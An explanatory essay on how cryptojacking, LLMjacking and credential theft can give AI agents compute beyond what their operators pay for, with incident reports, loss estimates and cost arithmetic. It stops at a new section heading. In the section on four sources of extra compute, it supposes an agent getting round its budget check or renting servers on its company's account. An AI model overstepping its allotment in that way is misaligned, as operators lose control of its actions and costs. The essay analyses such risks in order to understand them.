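# Cryptojacking, LLMjacking and free-trial abuse: AI compute beyond an operator's budget

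## Why an operator's budget might limit an AI agent

Cryptojacking is using someone else's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency. LLMjacking is using someone else's access to an AI model without permission. LLM stands for "large language model", the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In free-trial abuse, one person defrauds the seller by opening many accounts, or by signing up with payment details that will never clear, to get free usage repeatedly. All three practices give a person computing power, or "compute", at someone else's expense.

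AI agents need compute for everything they do. If an agent can use only as much compute as its operator can pay for, a person with little money can do little with agents, whether helpful or harmful. But theft and fraud can provide compute beyond that budget. How much they weaken the limit depends on how agents run up costs and how companies charge for them.

### Agents, operators and the cost of a step

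*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that pursue complex goals with significant autonomy, taking in their surroundings, planning, and carrying out multi-step tasks. In practice an agent is usually a language model in a loop, with software that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and on whose behalf it acts. An operator can be a bank with ten thousand coding agents or a student with a laptop and one API account. Legal and economic writers often say "principal" instead, a term from the economic theory of principal-agent problems and the common law of agency, both of which *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies to AI agents.

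Inference is running a trained model to get answers. Providers usually charge for it by the token, a unit of text about the size of a word or part of one, and they charge for both input and output tokens. This makes agents expensive because they repeatedly send the same text to the model. In each round, the model writes a response that calls a tool, and the software appends the tool's output to the record of the work, then sends the whole record back to the model for the next round. If each round adds *k* tokens, round *n* sends about *nk* of them, and *N* rounds together send *k*(1 + 2 + … + *N*) = *kN*(*N* + 1)/2. A hundred rounds of 2,000 tokens leave a record of only 200,000 tokens, but the operator has paid for about 10 million tokens of input. Caching reduces the cost, because providers charge a lower rate for text that the model has recently processed.

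In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured token use by running eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems, four times each. An average agentic task used 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single-round reasoning problem (the abstract gives 1,000 for both). Input tokens drove the cost even with caching. Two runs at the same task could differ thirtyfold in total tokens, and models asked to predict their own token use underestimated it.

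Extra tokens did not reliably improve the work, either. Accuracy tended to peak at a moderate cost, and in the most expensive runs, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. So compute limits what an agent can attempt, but it is a poor measure of what the agent gets done. Providers generally waive the charge for a request that returns an error, but the operator still pays for all the tokens an agent uses to produce a broken program.

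### How providers charge

Software reaches a model through an API, a channel for requests from one program to another, and identifies itself with an API key. Like a password or session token, the key is a credential, meaning that whoever holds it can act as the account's owner. According to *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the provider's system checks the credential, finds the account behind it, checks that account's permissions and remaining allowance, passes the request to the model, and records the usage against the account. These steps identify the account to charge but not who sent the request, so anyone who uses the key spends its owner's money. For example, a key for Google's Gemini models has no billing settings of its own and takes on those of the project in which someone created it, according to Google's *Billing*.

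New customers now mostly pay in advance. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* explains that most organisations buy prepaid credits and that their calls stop when the credits run out. OpenAI also puts new API accounts on prepayment, and Google has made it the default for new Gemini customers since March 2026. Larger customers with invoicing arrangements still pay in arrears, which also remains common in general cloud computing. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to AI models alongside its servers and sends monthly invoices for usage. Google's *Split charging cycles for online billing accounts* explains that customers who prepay for Gemini still pay later for the company's other cloud services.

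An account can spend more than its prepaid balance. Many accounts have auto-reload, which buys more credit from the owner's card whenever the balance runs low; OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* shows it switched on by default during setup. On the same page, OpenAI warns customers that usage can continue for a while after the credits run out, pushing the balance below zero. Google similarly warns that usage can exceed the spending caps customers set on projects, and lists agent sessions as one possible cause.

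Providers also set quotas on how much an account may use in a given time. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers and none for its custom tier. Anthropic separately limits requests and tokens per minute. Accounts move up the tiers as they build up a history; at OpenAI, an organisation's tier rises with the total credit it has bought. A thief who takes over an old account in good standing therefore gets a much higher limit than any new account would have. Owners can set lower limits, though OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a hard limit, which makes requests fail, from an alert, which sends a message while the spending continues.

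If a thief steals the API key to a prepaid account without auto-reload, the loss stops at roughly the balance. If the account is billed after use, the thief can continue until the quota stops the requests or somebody notices. Google's cost reports sometimes lag usage by more than 24 hours, which also delays budget alerts. Nobody checks whether the thief or the victim can pay for the requests before the bill arrives. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup* describes a case from February 2026, based on the account of the startup's developer. The three-person company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month with Google, but found $82,314 of AI requests on its key over two days, equal to about 38 years of its usual spending.

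### The budget limit

The claim that an operator's money limits an operator's agents can be put as an inequality:

*C* ≤ *M* / *p*

Here *C* is the compute the agent can use over some period, *M* is the money the operator can spend on it in that period (including any credit the operator must repay), and *p* is the price of a unit of compute. With $100 and a price of $5 per million tokens, an agent gets at most 20 million tokens. Input, output and cached tokens have different prices, so strictly, the sum of each quantity times its price must stay within *M*. For an operator with its own machines, *p* is the cost of chips and electricity per token. A provider's free tier gives a little compute even to an operator with no money, but this barely changes the limit as long as each person gets only one allowance.

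*On economics of A S I agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to stating the limit. It argues that an agent capable of catastrophic harm needs compute, that compute costs money and "someone has to pay", and that writers on AI safety underrate this constraint. It then estimates when various sorts of dangerous agent will become economically viable, and puts multi-week tasks for companies at late 2027 to mid-2028. But when compute is stolen, someone other than the operator pays. The operator's budget limits the agent only if the operator is the one paying, and a forecast of when an agent becomes worth its price has little bearing on an operator who doesn't pay it.

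*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) is about the shift towards getting better results by spending more compute on each answer. One consequence is that users with more money can get more capability. Another is that stealing a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) becomes less attractive if most of the expense lies in running the model, because the thief still has to pay for inference. This seems right for weights, but it doesn't apply to stolen API keys, which give the thief the use of both the model and the machines that run it.

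The limit would be desirable mainly because it would keep some operators from running AI agents on a large scale. Sharp and colleagues point out that running many agents at once lets an operator search more widely and pursue a task along several paths. If the limit holds, the operators who can do this on a large scale are mainly organisations that answer to customers, auditors and regulators. A reckless person with $200 could use only as much compute as $200 buys. The limit would therefore curb misuse and accidents without legislation. This assumes that operators with more money are more careful, which is a loose correlation at best. A rich firm can be reckless, and the limit would not prevent that.

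The limit set by a budget also weakens over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that the price of any given level of capability drops rapidly, so a fixed *M* covers more each year. Ord has suggested, in a summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that the dollar cost of agents' longest tasks may be growing even faster than the length of those tasks. Both can be true, because the first claim is about a fixed level of capability and the second is about the longest tasks agents can do at a given time. Together they would mean that small budgets keep gaining access to last year's abilities while the newest ones stay expensive.

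### Four sources of compute beyond the limit

An operator's agent can end up with more compute than the operator's money, or the operator's decision, would allow in four ways:

- The operator, or someone helping the operator, steals from a third party. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, an article for the security company Sysdig, includes under that name the use of compromised credentials and of exposed endpoints, such as a self-hosted model server that anyone on the internet can use because no login protects it. The victim pays.
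- The operator defrauds a provider, for instance by moving from one free account to the next as each allowance runs out. As Hou and colleagues observe, every single request may pass the provider's checks while the total exceeds what one user may have. The provider bears the cost, and no third party ever sees a bill.
- The operator buys from a reseller of stolen or fraudulent access. Often this is a relay, a service that forwards its customers' requests to a model through accounts the relay controls. The customer pays something, and as Morin notes, needs no technical skill.
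- The agent uses more than its operator allotted to it. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that do AI research, shows what an allotment looks like when it works: the software checks the remaining budget before each paid operation, and when the money runs out it refuses new ones and halts any training run in progress. An agent that got round such a check would be spending beyond what its operator had decided on.

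Theft and fraud add compute to the right-hand side of the inequality in an amount that doesn't depend on *M*. A reseller only lowers the price in the inequality, so a poor operator is still limited, but less tightly. An agent that overruns its allotment may not breach the inequality. If the operator has $10,000 and allots $100, an agent that spends $3,000 has overridden the operator's decision without exceeding the operator's means. Such overruns are relevant here because a cautious operator's small allotment is also supposed to be a limit. Token counts may not reveal an overrun. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can keep track of their budgets, separates the compute an agent uses for its own reasoning from the costs it incurs in its environment. An agent could stay well within its reasoning budget while renting servers on the company's account.

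### List-price value and outlay

Reports of stolen or resold compute often give a dollar figure, which can be either the list-price value or the outlay. The list-price value is what the compute would have cost at the provider's public price, and the outlay is what its user paid.

Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a student pays a reseller $40 to run 100 million tokens through an agent. Those tokens would cost $1,000 at list price, so the student gets 25 times the compute that $40 would buy legitimately. If the reseller used a stolen key, the victim may be billed about $1,000. If the reseller used fake trial accounts, nobody is billed, and the provider loses the cost of running the chips, which is probably less than $1,000. The student might never have spent $1,000 on the project, so a large list-price value is good evidence of how much compute changed hands but weak evidence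 of what anyone would otherwise have paid. The gap between the list-price value and what the operator paid is the most useful figure for judging whether a budget still limits an agent.

### What compute does not buy

Extra compute removes only one of the constraints on an agent. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which deals with agents in software companies, treats an agent's autonomy as jointly limited by money, tolerable risk and human attention. Because someone has to review the agent's work, a tenfold increase in tokens may only lengthen the review queue. Sharp and colleagues add the skill of the person giving the instructions and access to the tools and proprietary databases the agent needs, which cloud firms, software platforms and banks control. An AI agent also cannot legally hold a bank account or sign a lease in its own name, so it depends on a person or company to do so.

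Free tokens usually supply none of this, but stolen credentials sometimes do. The targets Morin describes include servers that connect AI models to a company's internal files and databases. An intruder seeking compute may also find data and permissions on the same machine.

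## Cryptojacking: stolen cloud machines used to mine coins

People mine cryptocurrencies such as Monero by running computers that guess at the answer to a numerical puzzle. The network sets a new puzzle every couple of minutes, and the owner of the machine that finds the answer receives new coins. A single machine almost never wins, so miners join pools, which combine the guesses of many machines and divide the coins according to the work each one did. An honest miner profits only if the coins are worth more than the hardware and electricity cost, while a cryptojacker profits from any coins at all because someone else pays for both.

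In a typical cloud case, the thief obtains a credential, often one that a developer has accidentally left in a public place, and uses it to start machines on the victim's account. Mining software on those machines connects to a pool, and the pool pays the thief's wallet. The cloud provider bills the victim for the machines. When the victim notices and shuts them down, the thief keeps the coins. (Miners have also used free trial accounts.)

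Attackers usually mine Monero. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) gives two reasons. Monero conceals payments, which makes the coins hard to trace once they leave the mining pool. It was also the most valuable coin of this kind that ordinary processors could mine, an advantage because most cloud machines have no graphics processor.

### Recent campaigns

A campaign against AWS customers began on 2 November 2025. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, the thief used valid credentials with something close to administrator rights and didn't exploit any flaw in AWS's own systems. Scripts looked up how many machines each account could run, and miners were working within ten minutes of the thief's first access. In the attack AWS describes in detail, the scripts created 14 groups of machines, each set to start with 20 and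 grow to as many as 999. Once those groups reached their limits, the thief started more machines directly to use up the rest of the quota.

AWS gave no total for the losses, but the settings allow a rough estimate. If all 280 machines (14 groups of 20) were the 16-processor type in AWS's example, at about 60 cents an hour each, they would cost the victim about $4,000 a day. The maximum of nearly 14,000 machines would cost about $200,000 a day, though few accounts have a quota close to that many machines.

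The thieves in another campaign of November 2025 needed no credentials. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attacks on Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. Ray accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it, and its developers tell users to keep it on a closed network, but many don't. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when they first investigated, though some were decoys and they confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. The attackers, who may have been active since September 2024, aimed to take about 60% of a cluster's processors and looked especially for clusters with Nvidia A100 graphics processors.

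Cryptojacking may not raise the victim's bill. If the machines were already running, the victim pays the same as before but gets less work out of them. Attackers also take capacity from each other. The ShadowRay attackers, for example, searched for rival miners and shut them down.

In August 2026 Microsoft described break-ins at three AI systems, again without loss figures. They suggest that a single break-in can involve both mining and the theft of model access. At a LiteLLM gateway, which passes an organisation's requests on to AI providers, the intruders copied the providers' API keys and prepared the machine for mining. At a Kestra system, which runs automated workflows, they installed a miner and searched for passwords and keys. At RAGFlow, a document-search system, they arranged to capture new API keys, but Microsoft detected no mining.

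### What a stolen dollar of compute yields in coins

Cryptojackers earn far less than their victims lose. The standard figure for this gap comes from Sysdig's 2022 study of TeamTNT, a group (possibly one person) that had been attacking cloud servers since late 2019. Its best-known campaign allegedly compromised more than 10,000 systems. Lang reports that Sysdig traced about 40 Monero coins to the group, worth some $8,100 at April 2022 prices. Sysdig tested many types of AWS machine and estimated that mining one coin took about $11,000 of machine time. On that basis, the 40 coins cost the victims more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar mined.

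The $430,000 is a list-price value, not a sum of actual bills. Some of the hijacked servers were probably running anyway and would have cost their owners the same without a miner. Sysdig also thought the group had other wallets, which would make both totals too low. This shouldn't change the ratio much, since each uncounted coin would have taken about as much machine time to mine as the others.

One real bill suggests a similar ratio. Digital Trends describes an AWS customer who was billed $45,000 after several weeks of mining that produced six Monero coins. At Sysdig's price of about $200 a coin, that is about $37 billed for each dollar mined.

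These figures are several years old, and the ratio changes with the coin's price. If Monero tripled in price and nothing else changed, Sysdig's $53 would fall to about $18. But a higher price attracts more miners, so each machine gets a smaller share of the same number of coins. Honest miners buy suitable hardware and look for cheap electricity, and keep joining until mining barely pays even for them. A cloud customer pays for a general-purpose machine plus the provider's buildings, staff and profit. The ratio today could be $20 or $100, but it is very unlikely to be close to $1, because then anyone could make money by renting cloud machines and mining on them.

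Lang wrote that mining on graphics processors would be more lucrative, but Ethereum, the largest coin that people mined that way, abandoned mining in September 2022. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the theft of graphics processors for mining "a goldmine" because an A100 costs $3 to $4 an hour on cloud platforms. That is the victim's loss, and the thief would earn as much only by renting the processor out at full price. The Monero software in the ShadowRay campaign also uses a puzzle designed to favour ordinary processors.

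### Turning the coins back into compute

Suppose an operator steals machine time, mines with it, sells the coins and spends the money on an agent. The inequality for the budget limit then becomes

*C* ≤ (*M* + *S* / *r*) / *p*

where *S* is the list-price value of the stolen machine time and *r* is the victim's cost per dollar mined. As before, *C* is the agent's compute, *M* the operator's own money and *p* the price of a unit of compute.

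With *r* at 53, the $430,000 of machine time TeamTNT stole adds only $8,100 to *M*. At $5 per million tokens, $8,100 buys about 1.6 billion tokens, enough for roughly 160 agent tasks of 10 million tokens each. The full $430,000 would buy 86 billion tokens, enough for 8,600 tasks. The ratio is the same if the operator rents hardware instead. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) gives a price of $32.77 an hour for an AWS machine with eight A100s. The $8,100 in coins would rent that machine for about ten days, and $430,000 would rent it for about a year and a half.

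So mining wastes about 98% of the value of the stolen machine time, before any fees for selling the coins. An operator with a large budget would hardly notice the gain, but it could matter to a poor one. Someone with $200 who mines with $10,000 of a victim's machine time ends up with about $390. Unlike stolen machine time, coins can be saved, so the thief can spend the proceeds months later, on any model, through an account that the provider has no billing reason to close.

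### Running a model on the stolen machines

Instead of mining coins, a thief who wants compute for an agent could install an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on the stolen machines. This avoids the loss from converting coins into compute, but whether it works depends on the type of machine.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, has up to a few hundred cores that can each handle varied and complicated instructions. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simpler units that perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and has its own very fast memory. Large models need both the arithmetic and the memory, but memory speed usually limits how fast a model can write. To produce one token, the machine must read every weight that the model uses for that token. If those weights occupy *B* gigabytes and the memory delivers *W* gigabytes a second, the model can produce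 at most *W* / *B* tokens a second in a single conversation.

Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each and all used for every token. It occupies 70 gigabytes. On a server whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most 1.4 tokens a second, which is painfully slow for an agent that has to write thousands. An A100 delivers about 1,500 gigabytes a second, so eight of them sharing the work could in principle reach about 170 tokens a second. (Real systems fall short of these ceilings, but the gap between the two kinds of machine remains large.)

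The model also has to fit in memory. Some of the miners in the AWS campaign ran in containers (walled-off portions of a machine) with 16 virtual processors and 32 gigabytes of memory each. The 70-billion-weight model would not fit in one of these even at half a byte per weight. Smaller models would fit, and models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token can run at a usable speed on CPUs with enough memory. That might be enough for an operator whose task is simple and not urgent.

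A large number of weak machines is more useful for mining than for running a large AI model. Mining machines work independently, and the pool only has to add up their results. When a large model is split across machines, its parts have to pass intermediate results to one another for every token, which is very slow between scattered servers on ordinary network connections. A thief with 10,000 hijacked small servers could mine on all of them or run 10,000 copies of a small model, but would struggle to run one large model across them.

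Cloud providers also ration GPUs more tightly than CPUs. AWS has separate quotas for the two, and an account that has never asked for large GPU machines usually can't start any. The typical stolen account therefore gives the thief plenty of CPUs and no large GPUs. The exceptions are accounts whose owners already do AI work, where a few more GPUs might also attract the least attention. The thief in the AWS campaign did request GPU machines, all from the spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. A miner can tolerate such interruptions, but an agent would have to save its work and start again elsewhere.

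Even a sufficient quota doesn't guarantee a machine. Brucato and Clark describe an intruder who broke into a company's AWS account on 28 November 2025 and tried five times to start a p5.48xlarge, an AWS machine with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each attempt failed with the message "Insufficient capacity", which means AWS had none free. The intruder then started a machine with eight A100 GPUs, ran it for five minutes at a cost of about $2.73, and shut it down for reasons Brucato and Clark could not determine. A script the intruder had uploaded was apparently meant for training a model on such a machine, but Brucato and Clark think reselling the compute is also a possible motive.

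That machine had 320 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than enough for the 70-billion-weight model. The largest open-weight models have a trillion weights or more and need at least 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, so they would have fitted only on the 640-gigabyte machine that the intruder couldn't get. A stolen account can therefore sometimes host a capable model, though probably not the best open-weight one, and five minutes is hardly enough to download and load it.

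The hijacked Ray clusters look more promising as hosts. Their owners had already obtained the GPUs, so neither the quota nor AWS's stock limited the attackers. The attackers used one compromised cluster to mine coins and kept a connection to it open for 22 hours, which is long enough for an agent to do a good deal of work.

### Slow losses and sudden ones

Before trying to start any GPU machine, the intruder of 28 November used the victim's account to call nine AI models that AWS hosts, including two versions of Claude Sonnet. This is a much easier way to run large models, because the provider supplies the GPUs and the thief needs neither a GPU quota nor an available machine.

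Losses from stolen model access can grow faster than losses from cryptojacking. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Google, which contrasts the "gradual resource consumption" of cryptojacking with the large spikes in charges that stolen model access can produce "in a matter of hours". A miner can spend the victim's money only as fast as the account can start machines, most of which cost between a few cents and a few dollars an hour.

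Google's contrast is too simple, however. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, says that mining in the cloud often results in "massive cost spikes", and a thief who starts hundreds of machines within minutes does not consume resources gradually. "Gradually" better describes mining hidden on a server that was already running.

Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, and Morin has called it "the new cryptomining". Google and Morin's employer, Sysdig, both sell cloud security, but a rough calculation supports their view. At Sysdig's ratio, mining brings in about two cents for each dollar of the victim's compute. A thief who could sell model access for a tenth of its list price would earn about five times as much.

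Some thieves still mine cryptocurrency instead of stealing access to AI models. *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that an intruder mined cryptocurrency on a hijacked server that had permission to use Amazon's hosted AI models. Much mining software spreads automatically and runs on whatever processor it reaches, so perhaps nobody checked what else the server could do.

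## LLMjacking: stolen access to AI models

LLMjacking gives the thief a model's answers directly, avoiding the wasteful step of turning cryptocurrency into compute. Sysdig coined the term in 2024, and it now covers three kinds of theft, which differ in who pays and what the thief can run.

### Keys, cloud accounts and exposed servers

In the simplest kind, the thief has an API key. Many keys leak because developers leave them in public code, and malware collects others. In September 2026 Okta, which makes login software, examined a batch of stolen data that criminals had posted on Telegram as a free sample. The data came from 5,871 infected computers and included 24 working API keys for AI services. Session tokens, which keep a browser logged in to a website, were far more common. The batch held 561 for Anthropic alone, though only 164 had not expired. A session token often gives access to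 just one person's subscription, with its usage limits, so it is probably worth less to someone who wants compute than a key to a large company's account.

A credential for a company's whole cloud account can be worth more than either, because it covers both servers and AI models. If the company has never used the models, the thief can switch them on. In 2024 customers had to request access to each model, but Sysdig found that the cloud companies usually granted it quickly, sometimes automatically. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several recent incidents the victim had never activated the AI service that the thief used. Anyone with a cloud account is therefore a potential victim, whether or not they use AI. Most cloud accounts also have no prepaid balance to run out. Unit 42, the incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, reports that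 thieves who get into a privileged developer's account can create new keys and remove the spending limits.

The third kind of theft needs only an exposed server. Many of these servers run free software such as Ollama, which doesn't require a login by default. No provider meters the use, so the owner gets no usage bill. The theft uses the owner's electricity and slows the server's answers, but the owner may never notice.

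*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two counts of exposed Ollama servers. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, lists nearly 20,000, while another team found 152,137 over 362 days. The second count is higher at least partly because it includes servers that were exposed for only part of the year. Thieves can find exposed servers quickly. The resale operation described in Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* tested its targets, on average, two to eight hours after public scanning activity.

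The owner's hardware limits which models a thief can run on an exposed server, and in most cases these are probably small. But Ollama can also forward requests to large models in the cloud, and a thief who uses those may be spending the owner's money.

For an operator with no money, keys and cloud accounts are the better prize, because they give access to the strongest models on sale.

### The first documented case

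Sysdig described the first known case in May 2024. The intruders broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and found cloud credentials that they used to reach Claude models hosted on AWS. Their script could check stolen credentials against ten AI services without running any real prompts. Sysdig also found signs of relay software and concluded that the intruders meant to sell the access.

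The case became known for a figure of $46,000 a day, which is an estimate of what such a theft could cost. The default quota for Claude 2 on AWS was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region (a group of data centres with its own quota). The model cost $0.008 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.024 per 1,000 output tokens, and Sysdig used the midpoint, $0.016. A thief who used the full quota would therefore cost the victim $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Sysdig assumed that the thief would do this in four regions:

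(500,000 / 1,000) × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

Sysdig called this the worst case and didn't report that any victim had lost that much. To reach it, a thief would have to use the full quota in all four regions every minute of the day, for a total of 2.88 billion tokens. The midpoint price also assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens, but agents use far more input than output. If every token were input, the maximum would be $23,040, so the maximum for a thief running agents would be closer to that. An account with higher quotas than the default could lose more than $46,080.

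Sysdig's follow-up, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. By then, thieves had also begun to enable models that the victim had not switched on. Sysdig counted more than 85,000 requests made with stolen credentials, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024.

MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reports that the victim was billed $24,000 to $30,000 for what is presumably the same burst, although it puts the number of calls at 80,000. That is 30 to 50 cents a call, depending on which figures are right. At that pace, a full day would have cost around $200,000, about twice Sysdig's newer estimate, so either the account had unusually high quotas or the bill is a high estimate. The burst lasted three hours, so the victim lost far less than either daily figure.

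### Losses in 2026

Google and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published the most recent figures in *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had dealt with several LLMjacking incidents that year, at organisations in finance, retail, technology and transport. Muncaster quotes the main finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before the thieves lost access.

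Two of the cases were thefts through cloud accounts. A group that Google calls UNC6993 got in through a misconfigured key for a service account (an account meant for software) and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges. Another thief signed victims' accounts up for pay-as-you-go billing, chose expensive models, and watched the billing pages to track the cost. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes both cases and adds that costs can reach six digits "in six minutes". That can't be right as a general description, because Google wrote of hours, and at $5 per million tokens, a thief would have to use more than 3 billion tokens a minute to spend $100,000 that fast.

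Google also reported more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours in one case, and a loss of almost $1 million at an organisation whose stolen access reached customers of the resale service Jet Night. The two figures probably concern the same victim, though press accounts differ on whether they describe the same incident. Sugue presents them separately, as "one incident" and "one case". Duggan's *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (2026) attributes both to Jet Night and a single victim. Antipov's *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours", 2026) also puts them in one episode, and Marc David's *Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag* (2026) lists the calls among Google's findings about Jet Night.

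The victim probably lost less than $1 million in those eight hours. A $1 million loss would mean about $2 a call, or 400,000 input tokens per call at $5 per million, which is very high for an average even if agents made all the calls. At the 30 to 50 cents a call of the July 2024 burst, 500,000 calls would cost $150,000 to $250,000. Models and prices have changed since then, but that range fits much better with Google's figure of over $100,000 in a day. If any victim had lost almost $1 million in eight hours, Google would surely have made that the headline. The eight-hour burst was more likely one part of a longer theft.

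Okta's article, published before Google's, lists three losses. One organisation lost nearly $1 million, an organisation that tests AI systems lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key, and a software architect received a bill for $25,000. Duggan describes what seems to be the $600,000 case and says the theft went on for three weeks. The average was about $29,000 a day, well below the worst days in Google's report, but the total grew large because the theft lasted so long.

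Unit 42 also described a loss of "nearly a million dollars" in an August 2026 article. Thieves connected exposed credentials to a relay within minutes, and charges built up before anyone discovered and contained the theft. Okta may be citing the same case. Google's case is probably a different one, because Unit 42 and Google's Mandiant are competitors and each describes its own investigations, but a victim can hire both firms. The three reports of almost $1 million could therefore describe one, two or three incidents, and adding them up could count the same loss more than once.

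These sums are what the provider charges for the stolen compute at list price. They are probably also real losses for most victims. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money, and that the cost can bankrupt a small business. The charges don't include the cost of the interruption when a thief uses up the quota and locks the owner out of the models.

None of the figures represents a typical theft. Mandiant and Unit 42 see only the victims who call them, and companies rarely hire investigators over a few hundred dollars. The owner of a stolen key with $20 of prepaid credit will probably replace it without calling anyone, and a large company with a big AI bill might not notice a modest theft for months. Duggan points out that Google doesn't give the number of incidents or victims, or the total loss. Business Standard (2026) reports that gaining access to AI models accounted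 for 16% of the attack techniques that CrowdStrike, another security company, observed against AI systems. That share doesn't measure how many victims there were or how much they lost.

The largest cases matter more for the budget limit than the average one, because they show how much compute an attacker can use through a single victim's account before someone stops it. At $5 per million tokens, $1 million buys 200 billion tokens, enough for 20,000 agent tasks of 10 million tokens each, while an operator spending $200 of their own money could run four.

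However, one operator rarely gets everything that a victim loses. If the thief resells the access, hundreds of customers may share it. MSSP Alert puts a single user's calls at 500 to 1,000 a day or more, so the 500,000 calls in eight hours could be the daily use of 500 to 1,000 people. At about 17 calls a second, they could equally have come from a single operator running 170 agents that each called the model every ten seconds. The number of calls is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the prompts were for.

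### What people did with the access

A bill shows how many tokens someone used but not what they asked for, so the best evidence of how people use stolen model access comes from Sysdig, which recorded prompts sent through stolen AWS credentials in 2024. About 95% were role-play, in which the model acts as a fictional character, and most of these conversations were sexual. Long chats can be expensive because, like agents, they keep resending the same text.

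Sysdig then filtered the prompts down to around 4,800. It doesn't explain exactly how, but these make up between 5% and 6% of the 85,000 requests, so they may be what remained after it removed the role-play. Some of the other users wanted help with ordinary tasks. A student at a Russian university was working on a project about a chatbot for timetables and grades. Amazon and other companies had restricted their services in Russia, so the student may have been avoiding the restrictions as much as the price. Other people asked the model to extract text from images, mostly adult material, or to help with a puzzle. The nearest thing to an agent was a script that the thief had asked a model to write. It kept several requests to Claude 3 Opus running at once and saved the answers to files.

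Careful thieves check whether an account is logging prompts, and some switch the logging off. Sysdig could record only the thieves who didn't check, so its sample probably underrepresents professionals. The burst of 11 July and another of 15,000 requests on 24 July made up almost 90% of the total. If the 95% refers to all 85,000 requests, as seems likely, it may mostly describe the customers of one or two relays that were popular with role-players. It doesn't show that 95% of LLMjackers are role-players. The sample is also more than two years old, and in 2024 even the best models were poor at the long tasks that people now give to agents.

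The evidence from 2026 is less systematic but includes agents. According to TechRadar, Google found thieves using stolen access for "agentic workloads" as well as for relays. One thief installed a hidden program on a victim's system that used a language model to work out how to carry out its instructions, then ran the resulting commands. Unit 42 says that many relay customers are software developers looking for cheap access, and that states might use relays to get training data for their own models. Neither Google nor Unit 42 gives counts, so it isn't clear whether role-play is still the main use. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, has warned of "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks" if companies don't secure their models. This is a forecast from a company that sells security services, but the hidden program shows that the threat isn't purely hypothetical.

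Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark studied exposed servers by building a decoy that looked like an Ollama server and listed models but ran none. They ran two versions, each on both a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and a university network, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The simpler version gave every prompt the same kind of fixed reply. The other kept track of each visitor's earlier requests and could do basic sums and repeat a word on request.

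Over the 84 days, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Nearly 80% of the requests were only queries about which models or software the server had. About 56,000 were for output from a model, and more than half of these were sums, such as 7 times 8, which are a quick way to check that a model is answering. Only 51 were for code, and the example that Elzer and colleagues give, a single line of Python to reverse some text, looks like another test. Another 19 were for harmful material, such as drug recipes. A few visitors produced much of the traffic. The typical address sent a decoy two or three requests, but one sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total.

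Some visitors tried to use the servers. Visitors from only 45 addresses made 3,832 attempts to download models onto the decoys, and about 500 of these were for models altered to no longer refuse requests. Others tried to install mining software, so even a server that advertises AI models attracts cryptojackers. In 172 cases the visitor instructed the model to pretend to be a more powerful one. Elzer and colleagues don't explain why, but this would help a reseller pass off a small model as a large one. Other visitors offered the model tools for reading and writing files, which Elzer and colleagues interpret as attempts to use it as an agent.

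The study is better evidence of how many people look for exposed servers than of what they do once they find one. Even that number is uncertain, because companies such as Shodan scan the internet for legitimate reasons and their requests can resemble those of thieves. Anyone who wanted a model for real work would have realised within a few prompts that the decoys didn't have one, and left. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoys to attack third parties, but the decoys could only do sums and repeat words, so they would have been useless for such attacks.

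## Free trials, promotional credits and fake accounts

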